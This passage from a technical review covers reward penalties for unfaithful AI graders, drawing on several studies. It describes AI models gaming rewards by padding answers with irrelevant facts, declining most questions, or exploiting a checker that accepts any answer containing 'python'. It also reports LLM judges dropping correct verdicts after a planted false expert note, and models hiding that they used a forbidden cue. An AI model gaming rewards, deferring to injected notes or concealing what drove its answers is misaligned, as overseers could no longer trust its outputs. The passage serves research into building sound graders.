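Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence for each claim was materially two-sided. Two of the four judges gave answers that met the validity conditions Xu had set in advance. They recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had earlier picked a side. They weren't just saying yes to the question, because they reported a conflict less than 12% of the time on claims where they had been right to pick a side. These two judges could therefore see the conflict, but a fresh conversation can't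 show whether they had noticed it when they gave their original verdicts.

The judges may be generally reluctant to withhold a verdict, since they picked a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient as when it conflicted. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, and Xu notes that nobody has measured how reliably annotators apply the "conflicting" label. If some claims with that label have a clear answer, the judges made fewer mistakes than reported.

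As with quotations in essay grading, a check on citations wouldn't catch the verdict on masks, because the judge could quote the refutation accurately. The verdict is unfaithful because it ignores the rest of the evidence. DeCert's scores for coverage and decision support are meant to detect this kind of omission.

### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could read an agent's full trace and, depending on the task, query the database, inspect files, run tests or search the web. The researchers had each judge grade a run three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated the grading with one added sentence, telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

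In one run, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work. When given a note saying that the agent had failed, the same judge ran similar checks and found that every requirement was met, but it wrote that it deferred to the expert and failed the agent.

The table covers five sets of tasks. It includes only verdicts that were correct without the note, so the note was false in every case.

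| Judge | Correct verdicts without the note | Overturned by the note | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 | 11% |

According to the paper's abstract, the note overturns up to 40% of correct verdicts, but the rate for a single judge on a single set of tasks ranged from 3% to 77%. The 77% figure comes from only 47 verdicts. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, at 76.3%. When false notes contradicted all its correct verdicts, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges.

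Three language models compared the gradings with and without the note and sorted the overturned verdicts by cause. They attributed 75% of Claude Opus's overturned verdicts and 67% of Claude Sonnet's to over-trust, meaning that the judge investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the same conclusion, but then went along with the note. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early. Opus 4.7 was one of the three models doing the sorting and had the deciding vote in three-way splits, so its own figure needs some caution.

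Deferring to an expert can be reasonable, since the expert may have seen something the judge missed. The judges couldn't know that these notes always contradicted their own verdicts and were therefore wrong about three quarters of the time. Because the notes also corrected some mistakes, Sonnet's accuracy barely changed (74.7% without notes and 75.1% with them), but Opus's fell to 62.3%. The judges also deferred when they had little reason to. For example, a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned 8% of correct verdicts.

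Notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success on four of the five sets of tasks. On web research, the former overturned 53% of correct verdicts and the latter 14%. An audit like that of Liu and colleagues would miss any good run that a note claiming failure had reduced to zero. The prompt for their second judge may also have a milder effect of the same kind, because it asks whether the first judge hallucinated and lists ways it might have done so. Nobody has tested whether this wording leads the second judge to reject too many scores.

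### Citing the evidence and following it

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the note still made a verdict worse or better.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| A short guide to careful judging, based on past runs | 8% | 13% |
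| A requirement to cite evidence for every criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that reverses a failing verdict if it cites no observed failure | 16% | 29% |

The two remedies that worked best told the judge how to treat other people's opinions, and the researchers wrote both knowing what kind of note the remedies had to counteract. Requiring the judge to cite evidence hardly reduced the harm, presumably because the judge had usually found the right evidence already. The second pass reviews only failing verdicts, the opposite of the OmniStepBench audit, but a judge can satisfy it by citing a minor flaw.

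This happened with a research task about the actors in *Captain America* films. The rubric required a link to a particular Wikipedia page, and the agent named the page in a footnote but left out the address. The judge accepted the footnote and passed the work in all three gradings without the note, but failed it in all three with the note, giving the missing address as one reason. The judge described the footnote accurately in both verdicts, so either would pass a check on citations.

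Catching these errors requires checking whether the evidence supports the verdict. For the customer records, a second model could read only the judge's findings and decide what verdict they support. If the findings show that every requirement was met, the second model should pass the work, contradicting the judge's failing verdict. Sauron's finalising step is meant to make this kind of comparison, but Sanayei and colleagues don't report testing it with a misleading note.

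The same check would not settle the footnote case, because the findings fit either verdict, depending on how strictly one reads the rubric. Nearly all of Sauron's disagreements with its human annotators were of this kind. A developer could instead grade the run with and without the note, as Brown and colleagues did. If the findings stay the same across repeated gradings but the verdict changes, the note must have changed how the judge read the rubric.

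## Setting the size of a penalty against an oracle baseline

A developer who penalises unsupported gradings must choose how the penalty enters the reward and how large to make it. If the penalty is too small, a grader that ignores the evidence can still earn more than one that reads it, while too large a penalty makes it best for a grader to commit to very little. An oracle baseline, the result a grader gets with trusted information such as expert annotations, can narrow the choice. It shows how much a grader could gain from the evidence and how often the check behind the penalty is wrong.

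### What each form pays a wrong verdict

The table shows four ways of combining a verdict worth 1 or 0 with a check on the rationale. The assumed support score is 1 for a supported rationale and 0.2 for an unsupported one.

| Form | Right, supported | Right, unsupported | Wrong, supported | Wrong, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.5 if unsupported | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Multiply by the support score | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
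| Set to zero if unsupported | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 0.5 if supported | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Setting the reward to zero, like multiplying, gives a wrong verdict nothing whether or not the page supports the rationale, whereas subtraction gives it a lower reward when the rationale is unsupported. In group-based training, the bonus has the same effect as subtraction, even though it gives 0.5 to a wrong but well-supported verdict. Every reward in its row is 0.5 higher than under subtraction, and the algorithm compares each grading with the group's average, so the difference cancels out.

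The choice matters most for work that is hard to grade. If all eight gradings in a group have wrong verdicts, multiplying and setting to zero both give them all 0, so the grader learns nothing from the group. Subtraction still gives the accurate rationales a higher reward. But once the amount subtracted exceeds 1, a wrong verdict with good support earns more than a right verdict without it. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) deliberately uses a similar ranking, with weights set so that an output whose stated confidence is faithful always earns more than one whose confidence is not. Such a ranking is harder to defend for an exam grader, because accurate remarks don't help a pupil who gets the wrong mark.

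Most rewards of this kind give correctness by far the most weight. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that answers questions by searching. A correct answer earns 1. Reasoning that makes proper use of the retrieved text adds up to 0.05, and an answer that follows from the reasoning adds up to 0.02, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.07. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies the additive form to individual sentences of reasoning, giving +1 to each one that the context supports and −1 to each one that it doesn't.

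Experts can also set penalty sizes in advance. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models turn ten to twelve documents into a military planning brief. Planning experts wrote requirements worth 9, 5 or 2 points and listed wrong moves that lose 5 or 9 points, such as treating a moderately confident attribution as confirmed fact. The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the points available. On a rubric with one requirement of each value, a brief that met the 9- and 5-point requirements but made a 5-point wrong move would score (14 − 5)/16, or 0.56. The researchers let scores fall below zero because a floor would hide further wrong moves in a brief already at zero.

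### How much of the evidence a grader uses

To judge whether a grader needs a penalty at all, a developer can measure how much of the available benefit it gets from the evidence:

use of evidence = (accuracy with evidence − blind accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − blind accuracy)

Suppose a grader marks photographed homework with an accuracy of 0.76. Its accuracy is 0.70 when the working is covered and 0.94 when the grader has a verified transcription. Its use of evidence is (0.76 − 0.70)/(0.94 − 0.70), or 0.25, because the grader gained 6 points of accuracy from seeing the working, out of a possible 24.

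*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) uses the same ratio for models that answer questions from documents. The ratio resembles normalised gain, a measure of how much of the possible improvement students make between two tests. Xia shows why all three scores are necessary. Two systems that both score 0.60 with evidence have gained different amounts if one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50. Two systems that both gain 0.30 also differ if trusted evidence would have raised one's score by 0.40 and the other's by 0.80, because the first has achieved 75% of its possible gain and the second 38%.

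The ratio has no useful meaning if the oracle score is no higher than the blind score, and it is unstable if the gap is small. In the circuits course of Sun, Chen and colleagues, the oracle score for identical deductions was 74.5%. Giving everyone full marks scored 72.1%. Using that as a stand-in for the blind baseline, Gemini 3's reading gives a ratio of 0.92 and GPT-5.1's gives −4.2. A different result on one of the 513 solutions would change either ratio by 0.08.

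Xia treats the oracle score as a reference, not a ceiling. The passages annotators pick may leave out a helpful neighbouring sentence, so a model can do better with the whole document and get a ratio above 1. Clipping the ratio to between 0 and 1 makes averages tidier but hides such cases. If two groups of questions have ratios of 1.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.8 before clipping and 0.6 after. Xia therefore reports both versions, alongside ordinary accuracy.

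The blind score also depends on what the developer withholds. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without the source documents reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, while every judge with the documents reached at least 0.775. In a test that withheld the question as well, a blind judge's balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, though the researchers had expected it to fall. A developer who had measured only the blind judge that saw the question would have overestimated how much the evidence helped.

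The ratio is useful as a check after training, but it doesn't give the size of a penalty, because it concerns verdicts and the penalty acts on rationales. If a grader's rationales improve during training but its use of evidence stays at 0.25, it has probably learned to write better reasons for verdicts it still reaches the same way as before.

### An older blind comparison for explanations

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made an earlier comparison of this type for models that explain their answers. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The observer, a small language model, first predicted each output from the question alone and then from the question and the explanation together. The improvement in its predictions measured how much the explanation helped.

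An explanation can also help by simply stating the answer. For a grader, this would be a rationale that ends "so the work deserves full marks". Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and they test for it by asking the observer to predict the output from the explanation alone. They couldn't just discard the explanations that leaked, because about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset did so, and about 97% in another. They instead measured the improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two figures:

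LAS = ½ × (improvement with leaking explanations + improvement with non-leaking ones)

Suppose 80 of a grader's 100 rationales leak the verdict. For these, the observer correctly predicts 60 verdicts from the pupil's work alone and 76 when it also sees the rationale, an improvement of 0.20. For the other 20, it correctly predicts 11 without the rationale and 12 with it, an improvement of 0.05. The adjusted score is the average of the two improvements, 0.125, compared with 0.17 if all 100 rationales count equally.

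This comparison withholds the explanation, whereas a grader's blind baseline withholds the work. It also has no oracle, so it shows how much an explanation adds but not what share of the possible benefit that is. Hase and colleagues then trained models to write explanations that helped the observer while penalising leakage, and this improved the adjusted score in some settings.

### A range for the penalty

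Suppose training could produce any of three kinds of grader. A reader grades the work on the page. A solver compares final answers and then fills in the reasons. A timid grader makes only claims that nobody could dispute, so it misses some errors. A detector checks the rationales, catching 80% of the unsupported ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones.

| Habit | Accuracy | Unsupported rationales | Rationales flagged |
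|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.85 | 5% | 13.5% |
| Solver | 0.90 | 40% | 38% |
| Timid | 0.80 | 0% | 10% |

The reader's flag rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.135, so most of its flags are false alarms. If the reward is accuracy minus L times the flag rate, then

- the reader earns more than the solver when 0.85 − 0.135L > 0.90 − 0.38L, so L must be above 0.05/0.245, or about 0.20
- the reader earns more than the timid grader when 0.85 − 0.135L > 0.80 − 0.10L, so L must be below 0.05/0.035, or about 1.43.

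| L | Reader | Solver | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | **0.86** | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | **0.78** | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.14 | **0.60** |

Setting the reward for flagged gradings to zero removes the need to choose L. If flags fall equally often on right and wrong verdicts, the reader's reward is 0.85 × 0.865, or 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the timid grader and 0.56 for the solver. The reader still comes first, but its lead over the timid grader is much smaller than its lead in accuracy.

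For the general condition, let a be a grader's accuracy and u its share of unsupported rationales. Let d be the share of unsupported rationales that the detector catches and f the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags. The flag rate is then

flag rate = f + (d − f) × u.

The constant f is the same for every grader and disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. The reader therefore earns the most when

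(a_solver − a_reader) / [(d − f)(u_solver − u_reader)] < L < (a_reader − a_timid) / [(d − f)(u_reader − u_timid)].

In the example, d − f is 0.7. With a perfect detector it would be 1, and the range would run from 0.14 to 1. A weaker detector raises both ends of the range by the same factor, so the penalty must be larger, but the range doesn't close.

There is a range of L that makes the reader the best choice only if, on a graph of accuracy against unsupported rationales, the reader lies above the straight line from the timid grader to the solver. At 5% unsupported rationales, that line is at an accuracy of 0.8125. If the reader's accuracy were 0.81, no value of L would make it the best choice, even with a perfect detector.

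### When the detector misses persuasive rationales

The flag-rate formula has the same structure as one in a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*. They consider a checker that accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ⁻. If r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

ρ⁺ + J × r*, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

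Training that subtracts the group's average removes the constant ρ⁺, so the checker's errors only scale the useful signal by J. The rationale detector's error rates are f = 0.10 and 1 − d = 0.20, so J = 1 − f − (1 − d) = d − f = 0.7. At J = 0 the penalty carries no information, and below 0 it favours unsupported rationales.

Both formulas assume that the detector's errors depend only on whether a rationale is supported, which is false if some unsupported rationales are more persuasive than others. Suppose the solver writes so fluently that the detector catches only 20% of its unsupported rationales, while still catching 80% of the reader's. The solver's flag rate falls to 14%, barely above the reader's 13.5%. The reader would now beat the solver only if L were above 0.05/0.005, or 10, but the timid grader overtakes the reader at 1.43, so no value of L works. With the other figures unchanged,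 this happens whenever the detector catches fewer than 27.5% of the solver's unsupported rationales.

A detector that caught only 20% of *everyone's* unsupported rationales would do less harm, because the reader would be best for L between 1.43 and 10. Low accuracy in a detector is less of a problem than a weakness that one style of writing can exploit.

Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion for rewards based on correct answers. In one experiment they cite, randomly reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions slowed learning, but the model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. In another, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", which the model could include at will. The model learned to exploit this error, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

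A detector's error rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A similar fall in the detection rate for the solver's rationales would close the range in the example. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

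Occasional access to a trusted oracle doesn't fully solve the problem. In experiments with exploitable errors, using an oracle's reward at every tenth training step let models that would otherwise have stopped improving keep improving, but more slowly. Preventing collapse required using the oracle at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger.

### When training cancels the size

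Some training algorithms remove the effect of L after the developer has chosen it. *EchoSpec* (2026) trains search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong one. If the agent is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should answer whenever p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 0.1, that threshold is only 9%. Yet agents trained with standard GRPO at that setting soon declined 61% to 79% of the questions they could have answered.

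This happens because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with no right answers, the only rewards are 0 and −λ. Both the distances and the standard deviation are proportional to λ, so λ cancels and even a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one.

When every verdict in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of a faithfulness penalty. Suppose a detector flags two of eight correct gradings. Each unflagged grading gets a reward of 1, and each flagged one gets 0.9 if L is 0.1, or 0 if L is 1. After the division, the unflagged gradings score +0.58 and the flagged ones −1.73 in either case. The range from 0.20 to 1.43 therefore applies only if training keeps the rewards in their original units. *EchoSpec* does this by subtracting the average and skipping the division.

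*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division but applies it to correctness and faithfulness separately. It then adds the two results with a weight of 0.2 on faithfulness, so the faithfulness signal stays about a fifth as strong as the correctness signal. On a task of predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, this raised the quality of the model's reasons from 3.44 to 3.72 on a five-point scale, while its classification score barely changed. However, the method first discards groups whose verdicts are all right or all wrong, where a faithfulness reward would have been the only source of information.

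### How researchers have chosen the number

Researchers usually try several values. Zhou, Feng and colleagues settled on weights of 0.05 and 0.02 because their model answered fewer questions correctly when either weight exceeded 0.05. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical question-answering model, combines an added faithfulness reward with a threshold that unfaithful answers fail. The table shows four of the six weights its researchers tried.

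| Faithfulness weight | Answer accuracy | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.56% | 58.7 |
| 0.2 | 74.85% | 72.4 |
| 0.5 | 75.12% | 82.6 |
| 1.0 | 74.05% | 86.2 |

The researchers set the penalty at 0.5, where accuracy is highest. But accuracy varies by only about one point across the table, and some of that variation could be chance, while the evidence score rises by more than 27 points. Someone who looked only at the evidence score would have chosen 1.0.

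Testing different penalties takes a lot of compute because each one needs its own training run. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this by varying the penalty for wrong answers between 0 and 10 during a single run and putting the current value in the prompt. The share of questions on which the model said it didn't know changed by only 8 percentage points over that range, compared with 34 points for models trained separately at each value.

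*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) penalises models for copying sentences from retrieved passages instead of writing an answer based on them. It derives the size of the penalty from the reward, using the smallest penalty at which a copied sentence receives no more reward than one the model wrote itself. In the example of the three graders, the same rule would set L at 0.20, where the solver loses its advantage. The researchers chose the minimum because a larger penalty would only push the model further away from the passages.

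A brief literature search found no paper that fits a penalty coefficient directly to an oracle baseline. The range above suggests how a developer could do it. Experts would label a sample of gradings from several versions of a grader, marking whether each verdict was right and whether the graded work supported the rationale. The developer would then measure how often the detector flagged each version and calculate the range's two limits.

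These limits would be rough because the differences behind them are uncertain. With 1,000 gradings of different work for each habit, the reader's lead of 0.05 over the timid grader has a standard error of about 0.017, and the gap of 0.035 between their flag rates has a standard error of about 0.014. Having every version mark the same work should reduce both errors. A penalty near the geometric mean of the two limits, here 0.54, would leave about the same proportional margin on either side.

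### What makes an oracle usable

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the expert labels, so the oracle needs rules about what counts as supported. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides such rules for 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the evidence can't support. One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no trials of prevention. A rubric written by a language model gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as though the lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect.

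Each task has a certificate that explains why the conclusion doesn't follow and what an honest answer must do. It also lists unsupported claims, contrary evidence, likely tricks, and the statements an answer is and isn't allowed to make. A model without access to the certificate checked each one by re-solving the problem from the question and evidence, and one of the researchers then reviewed all 169.

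An early certificate still made the serious error of allowing the answer "No, it does not reduce mortality" when the evidence on whether vitamin D reduces mortality was insufficient. That answer treated a lack of evidence as proof of no effect and dismissed a statistically significant result that pointed the other way. Qin and colleagues rewrote the certificate to forbid unsupported confidence in both directions. Annotations for a grader similarly need to confirm which steps in a proof are sound as well as list the real errors. If experts list only the errors, a detector can't distinguish an invented error from one the experts missed.

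Even with fixed certificates, results depend on the model that applies them. Qin and colleagues varied only the oracle's configuration, keeping the same 45 rubrics, scores and answers written to exploit the rubrics. The share of rubrics that rewarded a dishonest answer was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the configuration. The two stricter configurations also flagged all 15 answers that the most lenient one flagged, but all three used the same certificates, so an error in a certificate could affect all three results. A similar twofold disagreement about unsupported rationales would affect L, because doubling every grader's measured share would halve both ends of the range for L.

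Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues test a judge against experts before using it. The judge must agree with the majority of experts at least as well as the experts agree with each other on average, and it must reach an F1 of 0.80 on failed items. On 190 decisions by four planners, the chosen judge had a kappa of 0.54 with the majority, compared with 0.43 among the experts, and an F1 of 0.82.

The first requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because a majority vote removes some of the individual experts' mistakes. Adding the judge to the panel as a fifth member is a fairer comparison, and it left the overall agreement almost unchanged, at 0.41 instead of 0.42. F1 is also too coarse for setting a penalty. If half the rationales are unsupported, a detector with an F1 of 0.82 could catch 70% of the unsupported ones and never flag a sound one, or it could catch all of them and wrongly flag 44%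 of the sound ones. Setting flagged gradings to zero would do little harm with the first detector but would zero nearly half the good gradings with the second.

Human labels can also be predictable from surface features of the text, such as its length. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple models on such features alone, and these models reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. The makers of one dataset had tried to remove the advantage of long answers, and as a result the shorter answer was correct 59.7% of the time. A detector could do well on labels like these without checking any evidence.

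To avoid this, Chen and colleagues edit either the style or the substance of a text and observe whether the judge's verdict changes. It should change only when the substance does. At a common setting, their seven judges left the verdict unchanged after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. A developer could test a detector of unsupported rationales similarly, by rewording a sound rationale or by pointing its citation at a line that doesn't support it. The resulting flags would give estimates of f and d.

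The oracle should also be separate from the reward. Shao and colleagues did not separate them, using the same meta-verifier to train their proof grader and to measure its improvement. Zhou, Chen and colleagues use one model to reward reasons during training and a model from a different company to evaluate them afterwards.

The two judges also see different material. In the conference paper task, the evaluating judge compares the model's reasons with a senior reviewer's summary, which largely reveals the decision. If the rewarding judge saw that summary, the model could earn reward for echoing information it won't have when it makes real predictions. The rewarding judge therefore sees only the reviews the model has read.

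### When detectors disagree about who is unfaithful

Two reasonable detectors can still produce very different numbers. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined 10,276 cases in which twelve models had changed their answers to match a planted hint. A case counted as faithful if the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint, which is the sense of the word used in research on explanations. Three detectors examined the same cases:

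- A program that searched for set phrases found 74.4% faithful.
- The same program, followed by a panel of three language models for the cases it hadn't matched, found 82.6% faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found 69.7% faithful.

The detectors disagreed most about hints that gave someone's opinion, such as a professor's suggestion. On these hints, the program with the panel accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, while the reverse happened only twice. Models often mentioned the professor, but Sonnet didn't count the mention as part of the argument.

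A developer could compensate for a difference in strictness between the detectors by adjusting L, but the detectors also ranked the models differently. The program with the panel judged 1.1% of Qwen3.5-27B's cases and 28.1% of OLMo-3.1-32B's unfaithful, while Sonnet judged 31.7% of Qwen's and 19.0% of OLMo's unfaithful. Whatever the value of L, a penalty based on the program and panel would favour Qwen, and one based on Sonnet would favour OLMo.

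## How a penalty can reward the wrong behaviour

Even a penalty of a workable size can fail if the check behind it measures the wrong thing. A grader might avoid the penalty by padding its rationale with true remarks, writing a convincing rationale for a verdict it reached some other way, or accepting whatever the work asserts. If the check covers the grader's private reasoning, the grader might also learn to leave things out of that reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions, so it only partly applies to graders.

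### Padding with true but irrelevant claims

Many checks split a text into claims and count how many have support. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained five methods that are meant to make models' answers more factual. One of them, FactGRPO, uses a reward of this kind. With its released settings, the reward is

R = S / (1 + T) + 0.1 × W,

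where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that web searches support. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

Only W depends on whether the answer addresses the question, and it is worth at most 0.1. Suppose a user asks for a biography of a little-known garden designer.

| Answer | S | T | W | Reward |
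|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four claims about the designer, three of them supported | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same four, plus ten true claims about gardening | 13 | 14 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Only the ten true claims about gardening | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.91 |

Adding a supported claim always raises the first term, because (S + 1)/(T + 2) is greater than S/(T + 1) whenever S is no larger than T.

Training with FactGRPO produced a case close to the last row. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. For this reply, the first term was 0.93 and the second was 0. The model came from a run that had left out the relevance term by mistake, but a second run with the term behaved much the same. In both runs, biographies with more of this filler earned higher rewards on average.

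It is less clear that training on the reward makes a model pad more. According to the study's relevance labels, the average biography had 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims before training and 1.1 after. For general factual questions, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. This is a weak test, because the run had only about a tenth of the published training and the reward barely rose. The labels also overstate the filler. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels.

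A grader could pad more easily than these models, since any page contains trivial facts to report. Suppose a pupil correctly divides 16 and 64 by 16. The grader gives full marks and claims that the answer is 1/4, which is true, and that the pupil halved both numbers four times, which is false. Half its claims have support, so a multiplicative penalty cuts its reward to 0.5. If it adds eight true remarks such as "the answer is on the last line", nine of its ten claims have support and the reward rises to 0.9, even though the false claim remains.

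Amatya and colleagues suggest rewarding only claims that are both relevant and supported. A developer could leave irrelevant claims out of both S and T, so that padding adds nothing to the reward, or out of S only, so that padding lowers it. In the second row of the table, the first term would be 3/5 under the first rule and 3/15 under the second. The second rule deters padding more strongly, but it also penalises a grader whenever the relevance check wrongly rejects a useful claim. Given the 55% figure, the first rule seems safer. Another option is to set the reward to zero if the verdict depends on any unsupported claim, because padding cannot change that result.

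### Raising the score by saying less

A model can also raise its share of supported claims by saying very little, much as a grader can have an incentive to list few issues in a proof. FAITH, another method in the same study, produced answers of about one word. Its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, against 12 for the untrained model, yet it had the highest share of supported claims of any method.

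A third method, KnowRL, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. A model that is right with probability p scores 3p − 1 on average by answering, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. Amatya and colleagues gave 500 hard questions to the KnowRL model released by its developers. It declined 93.0% of them, while the model it was trained from declined 10.2%, and correct answers fell from nine to two. Reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that measure excludes declined questions.

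The refusal rate also depends on the training settings. When Amatya and colleagues followed the paper's full procedure, it stayed near 0.2%, but in four runs with other settings it reached 97% to 100%. Graders usually have to give a mark, so their closer equivalent to a refusal is a rationale that makes almost no claims. Reporting the number of claims alongside the share that are supported would reveal both near-empty rationales and padded ones.

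### Persuasive rationales

A model that checks a rationale has only text to go on. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested whether this encourages models to hide what determined their answers. They put a cue in the prompt that pointed towards an answer the reward model was likely to favour, and instructed the model not to use it. They did this in two ways:

- **Math Book.** The model solves a multiple-choice algebra problem. Its prompt includes a "math book" that contains the solution, with an instruction not to use the solutions. For comparison, the researchers replaced that solution with one to an unrelated problem.
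- **BiasQA.** The model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence about, say, a dental assistant and a patient. The instruction is not to rely on stereotypes about professions. For comparison, the researchers replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

The reward models scored the prompt and the whole response, including the written reasoning. In a test on Math Book problems, one of them gave high scores to correct answers whether or not the response admitted using the solution. Once the prompt included the instruction, scores fell for responses that admitted using the solution but stayed high for correct responses that didn't mention it. A model could therefore score highest by using the solution without admitting it.

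Ferreira and colleagues first had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The table gives the results for the larger of their two reward models.

| | Math Book, correct | Math Book, admits the cue | BiasQA, stereotyped | BiasQA, admits the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, with the cue | 74.7% | 2.2% | 56.9% | 22.9% |
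| Best of 16, with the cue | 93.3% | 1.2% | 73.1% | 32.6% |
| One response, without the cue | 57.7% | 0.1% | 49.0% | 10.3% |
| Best of 16, without the cue | 78.2% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 8.1% |

In BiasQA, selection made the cue's effect much larger. The profession raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 7.9 points in single responses and by 23.1 points in selected ones, while admissions rose by less than 10 points. In Math Book, the cue's effect fell slightly, from 17.0 points to 15.1. Accuracy rose there mainly because the reward model picked better solutions, which it also did without the cue.

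The proposed remedy is to tell the reward model what influenced the answer. The researchers had the model answer each question with and without the cue. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the response stating that the model had used the solutions or a stereotype, before the reward model scored it. In one version they added the sentence after any change of answer, and in another only when the answer had moved towards the one the cue suggested.

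The researchers then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring of ten responses to the lowest-scoring. They called a response unfaithful if it gave the answer the cue suggested but did not admit the cue's role, and the model gave a different answer when the cue was absent. The table shows how often this happened when they took the majority of 16 responses. The two reward models had 27 billion and 8 billion parameters.

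| Training | Math Book, 27B | Math Book, 8B | BiasQA, 27B | BiasQA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 27.6% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary reward | 39.0% | 35.8% | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| Sentence added after any change | 34.6% | 33.5% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Sentence added after a change towards the cue | 34.3% | 29.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |

The ordinary reward increased unfaithful responses in three of the four columns. The remedy reduced them in all four, but in Math Book they remained more common than before training. The researchers also tested the model's single most likely response. The remedy helped in 14 of the 16 total comparisons, and both exceptions were in Math Book with the larger reward model.

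The case for the remedy is much stronger in BiasQA than in Math Book. The Math Book test had 254 questions, so the fall from 39.0% to 34.3% amounts to about 12 of them. Accuracy with the solution available hardly changed between those two models (92.9% and 90.9%), while accuracy without it rose from 53.9% to 57.5%. The second model seems to have improved slightly at solving problems unaided, at least as much as it became less reliant on the solution. The remedy also did not teach the model to be open about the cue in Math Book, where the majority of 16 responses never acknowledged it.

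The comparison behind the remedy is also noisy. A model that solves only 58% of the problems unaided will sometimes get the second attempt wrong by chance, even if its first answer came from its own working. The added sentence would then be a false admission that the first answer came from somewhere else.

These models were answering questions rather than grading, and the researchers had planted the cue themselves. The method should carry over easily to cues that a developer can remove from a grader's prompt, such as a label naming the work's author. A grader's own solution is harder to remove, so the developer could instead replace the pupil's working with invalid working that reaches the same answer. If the mark stayed the same, the developer would add a sentence to the rationale saying that the mark didn't depend on the working, and a meta-verifier would then score the rationale. This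 method requires grading each piece of work twice, and it detects only the influences that somebody thought to test.

Using a more capable judge may not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that when answering models were trained against judges that reason before scoring, the models earned high scores with outputs that also misled other judges. A second judge's agreement is therefore only limited evidence that a rationale is sound.

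### When faithfulness rewards cost accuracy

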